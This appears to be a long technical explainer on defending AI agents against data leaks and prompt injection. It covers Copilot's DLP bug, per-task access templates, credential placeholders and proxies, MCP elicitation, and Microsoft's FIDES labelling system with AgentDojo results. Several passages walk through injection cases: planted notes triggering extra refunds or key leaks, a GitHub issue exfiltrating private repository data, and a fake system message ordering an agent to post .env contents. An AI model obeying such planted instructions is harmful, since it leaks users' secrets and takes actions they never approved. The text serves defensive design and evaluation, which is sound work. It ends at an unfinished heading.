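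### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot searched each employee's mailbox with that employee's permissions, so it did not have the Supabase agent's identity problem. But on 21 January 2026, customers reported that it was summarising emails labelled confidential. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a service notice quoted in *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*. The chat in Copilot's "work tab" was processing these emails even though customers had set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy.

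Copilot could return content from labelled emails that the user had written and that were stored in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of Outlook's desktop version, according to a later statement by a Microsoft spokesperson in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, but presumes that Copilot could also read whole threads in Drafts and Sent Items, including incoming messages. This seems likely, because replies often quote the email they answer.

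Microsoft maintains that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. On that account, Copilot showed employees content from their own mailboxes, not their colleagues'. But the policy was supposed to stop Copilot itself from reading that content. This matters even when the user may read the email, because someone who asks Copilot for a project summary to send to a client could pass on a sentence from a confidential draft without knowing where it came from.

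The fault lasted for at least about two weeks, from the first reports on 21 January until Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. It may have lasted longer, since it must have existed before customers noticed it and the fix did not reach everyone at once. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reported Microsoft's confirmation on 20 February. The spokesperson mentioned a worldwide configuration update for enterprise customers but gave no dates.

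Two checks should have applied to each email: whether the employee could read it, and whether its label excluded it from Copilot. If Microsoft's account is right, the permission check worked and the label check failed. Microsoft's claim that "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" seems to contradict its own notice, unless "intact" means only that the policies' settings had not changed.

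Microsoft blamed a code error without specifying it, and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* gives the same cause for the processing of the two folders. The control failed open, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether Copilot failed to read the labels there or read them and didn't enforce them.

The location of the check probably contributed to the failure. PostgreSQL enforces a row policy inside the database, so a bug in a program that queries it does not turn the policy off. The label check seems to depend on Copilot's own software, because the mailbox would not normally block employees from reading emails they wrote.

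Labels can also have different effects in different applications. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office apps can remain available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat. An administrator who tests a label in Word therefore doesn't know whether it works in Copilot Chat.

### How much of the user's access an agent should have

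Rittenhouse and Johnson argue that an agent acting for a person should not be able to retrieve any record that the person can't retrieve through the normal application. This rule does not settle whether the agent should have access to every record the person can retrieve.

The simplest policy is to let the agent read whatever its user can read. The company already maintains those permissions, so nobody has to write new ones, and the agent can handle requests that nobody predicted. This policy is also much better than using a shared service account with access to everything.

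Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, disagrees with this policy in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as less trustworthy than the people who use them. An agent may pursue a goal in ways nobody considered when granting the permissions, such as through an API the user could access but never meant to use. Inheriting permissions also gets complicated when one agent works for several employees with different rights, or passes part of a task to another agent. Scott would give each agent only the access its part of the task requires, then withdraw it. Immuta sells software for controlling access to data, so it would benefit if companies took his advice.

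Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* turns a similar view into a design for Cloudflare. In this model, an "agent" is a single run of a single task. Someone writes a template in advance that lists what the task may do, such as read three named tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system allows only what the template, the user's rights and the agent service's rights all permit. It then applies any further limits set by the data's owner. The agent can't gain more access during the run.

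Access can also shrink during the run. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. When protected data arrives, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to outside support but leaves the finance channel open. The agent receives the data only after every part of the system that enforces these closures has confirmed them.

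For the refund agent, the choice of identity has these consequences:

| How the agent connects | Orders it can read | What a planted instruction could make it read |
|---|---|---|
| Service role exempt from row policies | All | Any table the role has a grant on |
| Support employee's account | All that the employee may open | Anything else the employee may open |
| Customer's account | That customer's | That customer's other data |
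| Task template within the employee's rights | The one in the conversation | Only what the template lists |

The Supabase demonstration supports limiting an agent's access for each task, because the developer was entitled to read the tokens and an agent with the same rights could have leaked them. An access template for listing tickets would have excluded both the token table and permission to write. Microsoft's label policy already does this in a limited way, since it stops Copilot from reading some emails that the user may read.

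The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the templates. Silverlock acknowledges that policy owners may grant too much access to avoid support tickets, and that coarse restrictions will block harmless work. He proposes comparing templates with records of past runs and suggesting changes for a person to approve. Repeated refusals alone would not justify more access, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

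Vendors have an interest in this debate. Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing platform that Silverlock proposes for these controls, and Rittenhouse oversees several of AWS's security products. Cloudflare's own instructions for bots fall short of the model, since they replace the individual user's permission with an admin credential.

Many companies do not seem to enforce the limits they have approved. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a 2026 survey by 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. About 71 per cent said their agents could reach sensitive information. In about four in ten organisations, agents accessed data they were not approved to see, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Forty per cent of developers gave agents access that continued after the task.

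These figures are self-reported, and 1Password is building a product that issues credentials to agents, so they are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size. Excess access can also make an agent less accurate. One respondent described an agent that used its overly broad permissions to pull data from the wrong system. This led to inaccurate reports, which the company took a while to trace.

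### From permitted records to permitted fields

Even the narrowest access in the table above lets the refund agent read a whole order, because a row policy can't show the status and hide the fraud score in the same row. If the agent connects with the customer's account, it may receive a fraud score that the shop would never show the customer.

Databases can also use grants to restrict which columns a user can read. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, ordinary users may read every row of a list of accounts but not the column of scrambled passwords. A request for the whole table fails with an error, so users have to name only the columns they are permitted to read. The shop could give its refund agent a role that can read only the order number and the status.

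A column grant applies to a role, whatever task the agent is doing. The agent needs to check whether the customer's credit covers an exchange, but it doesn't need to see the credit to issue an ordinary refund. To hide the credit during refunds, the shop would need a separate role for each task, or a filter outside the database that adjusts to the agent's current task. A column grant also can't give the role access to only part of the staff note.

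Hiding a column can also expose rows. Developers often use a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, to show only some columns. On Supabase, views bypass row-level security by default because they usually run with the rights of the `postgres` role that created them. A shop that uses a view to hide the fraud score could therefore let each customer's agent read everyone's orders. In PostgreSQL 15 and later, developers can prevent this by turning on `security_invoker` for the view, which applies the row policies for whoever queries it.

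The label policy in Microsoft 365 is just as coarse, because it applies to a whole email or file. One confidential figure can keep an otherwise useful report from Copilot. Copilot can also read a home address in an unlabelled email, even when the address has nothing to do with the user's question.

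## Credentials an agent can use but not read

To pay a customer back, the refund agent needs each request to the payment service to include the key to the shop's account. The model never has to reason about the key's value, as it might with a field of the order, so developers can keep the key out of the context without making the task harder, as long as another program adds it to the request.

### How the key reaches the payment service

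The simplest design handles the key in the tool's code. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes a recurring mistake in which a developer makes the key a parameter of the tool and then has to put its value in the system prompt so that the model can fill it in. Anyone who persuades the model to reveal its instructions gets the key. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the recipient and the message, and the tool's code fetches the key and makes the call.

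This works when the agent can act only through prewritten tools. Many agents also have a shell, where they write their own commands and can print any file or environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they run). For these agents, the key has to stay outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where commands run. The model uses a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key in the sandbox's outgoing requests.

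Suppose the shop runs its agent in OpenAI's hosted shell and has registered a secret called `PAYMENT_KEY` for the payment service's domain. To refund order 4471, the model writes this command:

```bash
curl https://api.pay.example/v1/refunds \
  -H 'Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY' \
  -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -d '{"order": "4471"}'
```

The request leaves the sandbox with the placeholder still in it. The proxy checks the destination, finds that it matches the registered domain, and inserts the key. The payment service receives this:

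```http
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.pay.example
Authorization: Bearer demo-key-5520
Content-Type: application/json

{"order": "4471"}
```

The service calculates the refund and replies with `{"refund": "r-208", "status": "accepted"}`, which the harness adds to the context. The model has read the placeholder, the order number and the outcome, but not the key. If an attacker plants an instruction to send `$PAYMENT_KEY` to another site, that site gets at most the placeholder.

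The model can also name a connection instead of a placeholder. Anthropic stores some credentials under the address of an MCP server and adds the right one whenever the agent connects to that address, so the model only has to call the tool.

### Placeholders at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI calls its version domain secrets. The developer supplies a domain, a name and the secret value when setting up the environment. According to OpenAI, the raw value does not persist on its API servers or appear in the model's context. The hosted environment has no outbound network access by default. To enable it, an administrator lists the domains the organisation permits, and the developer then lists the ones each request needs. Requests that name a domain outside the organisation's list fail.

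Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* covers Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents. Developers store each end user's credentials in a vault, and the API never returns the secret values. An environment variable inside the sandbox holds a meaningless string, which Anthropic replaces with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox.

The developer sets which hosts may receive each of these credentials, either by listing them or by choosing "unrestricted". Anthropic strongly recommends a list. A second setting determines whether the replacement applies to the request's headers, its body or both, and the default is both.

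That default is risky because agents often build the request body from material they are working with. Suppose the payment service accepts a free-text reason for each refund and emails it to the customer. A planted instruction could make the agent write the key's placeholder as the reason. Anthropic would then insert the real key, and the payment service would email it to the attacker. The host restriction wouldn't prevent this, because the payment service is an allowed host. If the shop allowed replacement only in headers, the attacker would receive the useless placeholder instead.

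Restricting a key's destinations does not restrict the agent's other traffic. Pluto Security reports that Managed Agents have full outbound internet access by default, so an agent that can't send the key elsewhere might still send out customers' email addresses. Deno's sandbox also ties each secret to named hosts but leaves the network open unless the developer restricts it.

In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the proxy protects only the secrets that the developer has registered. According to Anthropic's instructions, developers who run the sandbox themselves need their own proxy. Docker provides one for its sandboxes that keeps the real key on the host machine and shows the agent a stand-in such as `proxy-managed`. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a proxy that is off by default. Until someone turns it on, OpenClaw does not put stored secrets into the environment of the commands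 it runs, which protects the secrets but causes commands that need them to fail.

Placeholders also break some programs. A program that checks the format of its key at startup may reject the placeholder. Others, including many AWS clients, use the key to sign each request instead of sending it, and a signature calculated from the placeholder is invalid. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a separate type of secret for programs that check the format, as an alternative to putting the real key back into the sandbox.

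### A web page instead of a form in MCP

Sometimes the user still has to supply the credential. If the shop's payment tool runs on an MCP server, an employee may first need to connect the shop's payment account. MCP lets a server ask for such input during a tool call, a feature called elicitation. In form mode, the client displays a form and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client sends the user to a web page.

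Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) prohibits servers from using a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Servers must use a web page for these (URL mode), but can use a form to request ordinary details such as a name or email address. The proposal that introduced URL mode argued that credentials "must never transit through intermediary systems", which include the client.

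For the payment account, the exchange would work as follows:

1. The agent calls the tool, and the server replies that it needs input, with the page's address and a reason.
2. The client shows the employee the full address and asks for consent. It must not load the page beforehand.
3. The client opens the page in a browser whose contents neither the client nor the model can inspect.
4. The employee enters the key, and the server stores it under that employee's identity.
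5. The client repeats the original tool call, and the server makes the payment request with the stored key.

When the employee consents in step 2, the client learns only that the page may open. Until July 2026, a server could notify the client when the user had finished, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists that message as removed. The client now finds out by repeating the call.

The link creates a phishing risk. An attacker can start the connection from their own account and send the link to a colleague. If the colleague completes the sign-in, the server might attach the colleague's payment account to the attacker's session. Servers must therefore verify that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request.

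MCP treats a request that doesn't specify a mode as a form request, and a client that declares support for elicitation without naming a mode as supporting only forms. The ban on asking for secrets through forms works only if the server complies. An API key field is ordinary text, with no special type that a client could block, so a careless or malicious server can still ask for a key, and the user has to notice the request.

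The client reads whatever the user enters in a form. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* describes the data as also passing through the model's context. The specification mentions only the client, so whether the data reaches the model probably varies between clients.

Many clients can't open the web page. Vercel compared ten in August 2026 and lists VS Code, Codex and Cloudflare's Agents SDK as supporting both form mode and URL mode. Claude Code's documentation describes both, but a user has reported that URL mode fails. Goose and Vercel's own AI SDK support only forms, and Gemini CLI and Claude.ai support neither mode. With any of these four, a server that needs a key has no permitted way to request it through MCP, so it should fail closed and let the employee connect the account elsewhere. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, also forbids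 using forms to collect secrets.

### Signing in to a browser the agent controls

Agents that operate a browser need a different arrangement, because they normally see the page where the user would type a password. OpenAI first addressed this in its ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available and which worked from screenshots of a remote browser. At a login page, the agent paused, asked the user to take over, and captured no screenshots until the user returned control, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

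The current product for such tasks is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that at launch the browser accepted no credentials and a task stopped if a site required a sign-in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026. Before the form appears, a separate AI model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the address and the live page.

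What the user types into the form goes straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model cannot see the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them. The form appears without special configuration, but it can't protect a password that the user types into the chat.

The ChatGPT desktop app has a different browser, in which the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter credentials in the browser, never in the chat, and says ChatGPT can wait while they sign in. It does not say that ChatGPT stops observing the page while it waits, so users shouldn't assume that it does. A shared browser like this would also be the wrong place to open an MCP sign-in page, because the model must not be able to inspect that page.

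After a sign-in, the cloud browser keeps a cookie, a small file that identifies the signed-in user to the website. According to Notebookcheck, this cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or a second factor. The cookie lasts until it expires or the user clears the browser's data in ChatGPT's settings. Even if the model never reads the cookie, the agent can use the account in later tasks.

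### Who can read the secret

The three designs divide access to the secret as follows. "Tool server" here means the service or website that needs the credential, or the MCP server that collects it.

| | Placeholder at OpenAI or Anthropic | MCP web page | ChatGPT cloud browser form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The placeholder | Neither the page nor the user's entries | Not the username or password; later, the signed-in pages |
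| Harness | The sandbox holds the placeholder; the proxy handles the real key | The page's address and whether the user agreed to open it | The remote browser receives the password; ChatGPT does not store it |
| Tool server | The real key | The key or token the user provides | The username and password |
| User | Only what the developer displays | The address, the page and their own entries | The address, the form and their own entries |
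| Does the default protect the secret? | No, the developer must register it | No, the server must request a web page | Yes, if the user types it into the form |

### Secrets in replies and second copies

A placeholder protects the key only in the outgoing request. If the service repeats the key in its reply, the harness may add the key to the context with the rest of the tool result, and an execution trace may store it.

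One of OpenAI's own examples shows this risk. The developer registers a dummy secret, `debug-secret-123`, and asks the model to send it to `httpbin.org/headers` and describe the reply. That address returns the headers of any request it receives, so the reply would contain the secret unless the proxy removes it. OpenAI's assurance about the model's context implies that the secret stays hidden, but its documentation doesn't describe any scanning of replies. The more cautious Java version calls a different address, discards the body of the reply and asks the model for only the status code. Developers can test whether the proxy removes the secret by running the first version with a dummy key.

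Anthropic says it replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so when a program uses a long-term secret to obtain a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. Anthropic advises developers to obtain the token themselves and store it in the vault. A service that quoted the original key in an error message would presumably expose it in the same way.

Docker covers part of this gap. For the agents it supports, it runs the OAuth sign-in on the host machine, so the token that grants access to an account never enters the sandbox. Its proxy also masks tokens in OAuth replies unless a developer sets `passthrough` to true. This masking covers only one predictable kind of reply, so it would probably miss a key in an error message.

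A harness could catch more leaked keys by searching every reply for the exact keys it has inserted. This is more reliable than pattern-based redaction, which depends on guesses about what a secret looks like, but it would miss a key that the service had encoded or split up.

The proxy also can't protect a copy of the key that it doesn't manage. Auth0 warns that "ignore files", which list the files a coding agent shouldn't open, may stop the agent from opening a file of passwords but don't protect a key that the developer's code has already put into the prompt. An agent with a shell can also print the environment variables on its machine, including any keys stored there. The attack that made Claude Code leak API keys through `ping` relied on the agent being able to read these variables. Auth0 considers it safe to keep keys in environment variables, which holds for an agent with a few fixed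 tools.

Managed Agents may contain a second copy too. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* explains that Anthropic uses an access token to copy a code repository into the sandbox and embeds the token in the settings of Git, the program that tracks the code. It also concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials, but this is wrong if Git's settings contain the token itself, because a command can print those settings. A developer can check whether they do by using a token that grants access to a test repository.

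### Misuse of a key the agent cannot read

Even if the key never leaks, the agent can do anything the key permits. Suppose the staff note on order 4471 contains a planted instruction to refund ten other orders. The agent writes ten more commands with the same placeholder, and the proxy inserts the key each time because the destination is correct. Hiding the database credential from the agent would not have helped in the Supabase demonstration either, because the agent could read the private table through the connection without seeing the credential.

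A credential may also give authority to agents that don't need it. In a Managed Agents session with several agents, vault credentials apply to all of them, so an agent meant only to draft emails might be able to issue refunds.

A signed-in browser gives an agent even broader authority. OpenAI describes an attack in which a malicious comment on a website tells the agent to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker. The agent can read emails that reset other passwords even though it has never seen the Gmail password. As a partial safeguard, the cloud browser asks for permission before it opens a new site and requires separate confirmation for bookings and payments, according to Notebookcheck. Once the user has approved the email site, the agent can read messages there without separate confirmation.

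If the payment service offers a key that can issue refunds but not make other payments, the shop can use that key. It can also replace the shell command with a fixed `refund_order` tool. The tool's code would hold the key and reject any order except the one in the current conversation, so the planted instruction could not make the agent reveal the key or refund the ten other orders.

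## Hiding tool results behind labels: Microsoft's FIDES

A fixed refund tool limits what a planted instruction can achieve, but the agent still reads the staff note containing it. The shop could withhold the note, but the agent might then miss the earlier refund made by phone. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, lets an agent use such a note without showing it to the model that chooses the actions. The harness keeps the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Labels on the text determine what the agent may do with it.

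FIDES uses information-flow control, in which software tracks the labels on data as a program combines it, then checks them before the program sends or acts on the result. A database's access rules determine whether the agent may read an order. Information-flow control also restricts what happens to the order afterwards, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered the harder problem in 1975.

### From Denning's lattice to FIDES

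Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in 1976. As Girrens and Wang (2026) summarise it in *SPA*, every value has a security class, and information may flow from a source to a destination only if the order of their classes permits it. The classes form a lattice, so for any two of them there is a least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. If a program combines a public price list with a confidential contract, the lattice gives the class of the result without a separate rule for that combination.

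In a conventional program, software can track which variables each line uses and pass their labels on to the result. A language model's output can draw on anything in its context, so once the model has read the staff note, the whole context has to take on the note's label.

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which reduces this problem by dividing work between two models. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the planning model can call tools but receives only the names of variables that hold untrusted text. A second, isolated model reads the text but has no tools, so even a successful injection cannot directly trigger an action.

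CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier system works. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and passes text to the isolated model when the program needs to extract something from it. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy function checks these records before each tool call. An injection can change an extracted value, such as a date or an address, but cannot rewrite the program.

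*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES. The main difference is that FIDES plans one step at a time, and its planning model may open a variable and read the hidden text if it has to, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards. This approach suits requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where the model can't choose its actions until it has read the list.

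### A staff note as a variable

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on FIDES and labels the staff note as untrusted and readable only by staff. The tool or a wrapper around it attaches the labels, either to the whole result or to single fields. When `get_order` returns, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the current context. It passes on fields that would leave the context's label unchanged and stores fields with stricter labels in variables.

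The refund could then proceed like this:

```text
get_order("4471")
    status:      "delivered"
    staff_note:  #get_order_0.staff_note

query_llm("Has anyone already refunded part of this order?",
          input = #get_order_0.staff_note,
          output = yes/no)
    #query_llm_0

inspect(#query_llm_0)
    no

refund_order("4471")
```

The planning model receives the name of the variable that holds the order's staff note, but not the note itself. It writes a question about the note, and the isolated model reads the note and answers. The software that runs the isolated model forces the answer into the requested format, so the isolated model can't return a paragraph of new instructions. FIDES puts the answer in another variable, which the planning model has to open before using the answer.

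The answer is still untrusted because it comes from an untrusted note. But FIDES also records the answer's type, and ranks types by how much information they can carry: yes-or-no values carry the least, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can allow a refund based on an untrusted yes or no, but not one based on untrusted text.

Before `refund_order` runs, FIDES checks the label of the decision to make the call and the label of each argument, and it can set different requirements for them. For example, when an agent sends a colleague a summary of three emails, a policy could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body. The planning model passes the summary to the messaging tool by its variable name. A malicious email could then corrupt the summary but couldn't make the agent send it to someone else.

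A single false answer could still make the agent refund too much. If the staff note includes text pasted from a customer's email, the customer could plant a sentence that makes the isolated model answer "no" when there has already been a partial refund. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can manipulate the isolated model, and suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters. For the shop, reading the separate yes-or-no field for earlier refunds would be safer than asking the isolated model about the note.

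FIDES can also leak information through the sequence of tool calls, because its formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only data that passes directly into a call. If the agent contacts an outside investigator only when the fraud score is high, the investigator learns something about the score even if the message omits it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, since under it the agent could hardly send anything out after reading confidential data.

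### Readers of combined data

The label rules in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* use a list of permitted readers for confidentiality and a mark of "trusted" or "untrusted" for integrity. If the agent produces something from two pieces of data, `x` and `y`, the rules are:

```text
readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(result) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
may send(result) only if recipients ⊆ readers(result)
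```

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists remain, and ⊆ means that every recipient must be on the resulting list.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet, has also written to Alex. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read anything it writes. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without a review, which prevents it from accidentally telling him the sales figures.

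If Priya had copied Marco into her email, its readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could answer Marco by itself.

The rule is stricter than a careful assistant would be. A reply to Marco about a lunch appointment would need a review too, because the harness can't tell whether the sales figures influenced it. A reply to Priya would also need one, because she isn't a permitted reader of Marco's email. If Priya's email stays hidden in a variable while the agent answers Marco, the reply keeps the label {Alex, Marco} and needs no review.

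### The GitHub repository leak

Labels can also stop a deliberate leak. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with a developer's code repositories, some of which may be private. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, reconstructs an attack that researchers had demonstrated on this server:

1. A developer asks the agent to address the open issues in a public repository.
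2. One issue, written by an attacker, asks for a new chapter in the README, the repository's introductory file. The chapter should describe the author and list their other projects.
3. The agent lists every repository the developer can access and reads the README files, including one in a private repository that contains personal information.
4. It writes this information into the public README.

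The agent had permission for every call. The developer could have given it a credential for only the public repository, but then it couldn't do legitimate work that also involves the private one. Microsoft's policy lets the agent read both. Reading the issue makes its context untrusted, and reading the private file makes it private. An agent whose context is both untrusted and private may not post publicly, so the harness blocks step 4. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

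Ntousakis's own system, SAMOS, intervenes one step earlier. It is a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers, and it labels tools instead of data. Each tool has one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for where it writes, and each label is either "high" or "low". Once the agent has read the public issue, SAMOS gives the session a low label and rejects its attempt to read the private repository.

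This keeps the private file out of the context entirely, which Microsoft's policy does not. But the agent then can't consult private code to answer a public bug report, even if it would never publish any of that code. Labels on tools also don't suit this server well, because the same tool reads public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either that the tool report the confidentiality of each file it reads, or that developers split it into two tools. The thesis tests SAMOS on only this attack and gives no figures for how often SAMOS would block ordinary work.

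### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft worked with GitHub on two prototypes, one on each side of an MCP connection. The labels travel in the `_meta` field of tool calls and results, so programs that don't support labels can ignore them. A label can apply to the whole result or to a single value inside it.

The server prototype is an optional feature of GitHub's MCP server, which developers switch on with a request header. The feature gives each result a single label. Files and issues from public repositories are "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories are "private" and "trusted". Treating private repositories as trusted is a simplification, because an employee might copy a customer's bug report into a private issue, and any injection in the report would then count as trusted.

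The client prototype is an experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. The agent keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every call. When a call violates a policy, the user sees a dialog. The prototype has built-in policies for some of the GitHub MCP server's tools, but according to Microsoft it does not yet cover the rest or any other MCP server.

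To try labels with other servers, Microsoft released a gateway that adds labels and policies to existing tools. For each tool, someone has to provide a schema for its output, a Python function that calculates the output's label, and a policy. Microsoft suggests developers could save work by using hints that MCP tools already provide. For example, a tool that only reads data from a closed system could always run, and the results of any tool that reaches the open internet could count as untrusted.

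The third prototype is part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker's report includes a fake system message that tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains API keys, and post the contents as a comment. Suppose the model obeys:

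| Action | Label of the context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read `.env` | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post the contents as a public comment | Unchanged | Blocked, or held for a person's approval |

The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the private label blocks the comment. If the report had contained an instruction to overwrite a file, a different rule would have applied, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted input.

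Microsoft turned off automatic hiding for this demonstration to show that the checks work even if the model reads the attack and follows it. With the default setting, the main model receives a variable name in place of the bug report, and the isolated model reads the report if needed. The isolated model can answer only one question at a time and can't hold a conversation. A cheaper model can do this job, but isolation still adds a model call, and the agent has to work from summaries.

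The demonstration also shows why labels don't replace the credential proxies in the previous section. By the time the harness blocks the comment, the keys in `.env` are already in the model's context, and the company hosting the model has received them.

Microsoft first claims that FIDES refuses to post a comment while any untrusted text is in the context, but in its walkthrough of this example, the comment fails only because the context has become private. If the walkthrough is right, an attacker could still make the agent post a misleading public comment that contains no private data. Developers should test this case themselves.

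### The sample messaging policy

Microsoft published a complete sample policy for a tool that sends messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy first asks the Teams server who belongs to the channel, then compares the members with the permitted readers of the message. In simplified form, it works like this:

```text
missing = channel members who are not permitted readers

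if the context is trusted:           allow
else if missing is empty:            allow
else if count(missing) >= 0:         ask a person
else:                                deny
```

In a trusted context, the policy allows the message regardless of the list of readers, so the agent may send confidential text to people who aren't on it. Microsoft calls this robust declassification, meaning that the agent may release confidential information but a prompt injection can't cause the release. Costa and colleagues argue that a release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional.

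A policy based on that assumption doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes. Suppose Alex's company labels emails from colleagues as trusted. After reading the emails from Priya and Marco, the agent could post the sales figures in a channel that includes Marco, and the policy would allow it. The policy would block the post only if at least one of the emails were labeled untrusted. To prevent accidental leaks, a company has to check the readers in every context, trusted or not, an option that Costa and colleagues also describe.

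In an untrusted context, the policy allows the message if every member of the channel is a permitted reader. In Microsoft's sample call, the context is untrusted and two people may read the message. The agent can send it if those two are the channel's only members. If there is a third, the policy refers the decision to a person and identifies the user who would gain access.

The final branch is unreachable as long as the policy can count the missing readers, because a count is never below zero. In practice, the sample therefore allows a message or asks a person, but doesn't refuse a message outright. The sample also depends on a correct member list. If the Teams server returned an empty list by mistake, the policy would count no missing readers and allow the message. A developer who adapts the sample should add a branch that rejects an empty list.

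### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. They paired each task with every attack in the same environment and assumed the attacker knows which tools the agent has. GPT-4o served as both the planning model and the isolated model, and each figure is an average over five runs.

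The comparison included a basic agent with no hiding and a "variable passing" agent that cannot open a variable or query an isolated model. The researchers ran each agent with and without label checks before tool calls. The completion rates below are from runs without attacks, with the four environments weighted equally.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 84% |
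| Basic, with checks | 0 | 42% |
| Variable passing, no checks | 0 | 46% |
| Variable passing, with checks | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. In most of these cases, either AgentDojo counted an attack as successful even though a policy had blocked the call, or the policy permitted the message.

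Without label checks, FIDES prevented most attacks by hiding untrusted text, but 21 still succeeded because its planning model could open a variable and act on what it read. A filter that removes unneeded tools at the start of a task did about as well, letting 20 attacks through. Only the agents with label checks and the very limited variable-passing agent stopped every attack.

The score of zero depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack in the benchmark could appear, but a company can't choose labels this way for attacks it hasn't seen. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often people will get them right.

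With GPT-4o, FIDES with checks completed eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. According to the paper's introduction, hiding text without checks reduces task completion by only 6.3 per cent. The detailed results for GPT-4o show a drop of almost 24 points, so the introduction's figure may refer to a stronger model.

Stronger models seem to handle the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks rose to 16 points, and its completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are old, so current ones might lose less performance. The blocking doesn't depend on the model's ability.

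The policies made some failures unavoidable. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids. In another banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It left the untrusted description of the transaction hidden, judged a payment suspicious by its size alone, and changed the password. This violated no policy, and AgentDojo counted it as a success, but the agent had decided with less evidence than a person would want.

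The researchers also left limited answers, such as yes or no, out of this evaluation because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The results therefore provide little evidence about questions like the one the refund agent asks about the staff note.

Kolluri and colleagues, citing FIDES and CaMeL, write that deterministic defences reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. They consider the usual comparison with an unprotected agent unfair, because the protected agent has to finish without human help and every blocked call counts against it. The unprotected agent also gets credit for actions that a real product would hold until a person approved them.

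### Asking a person less often: PRUDENTIA

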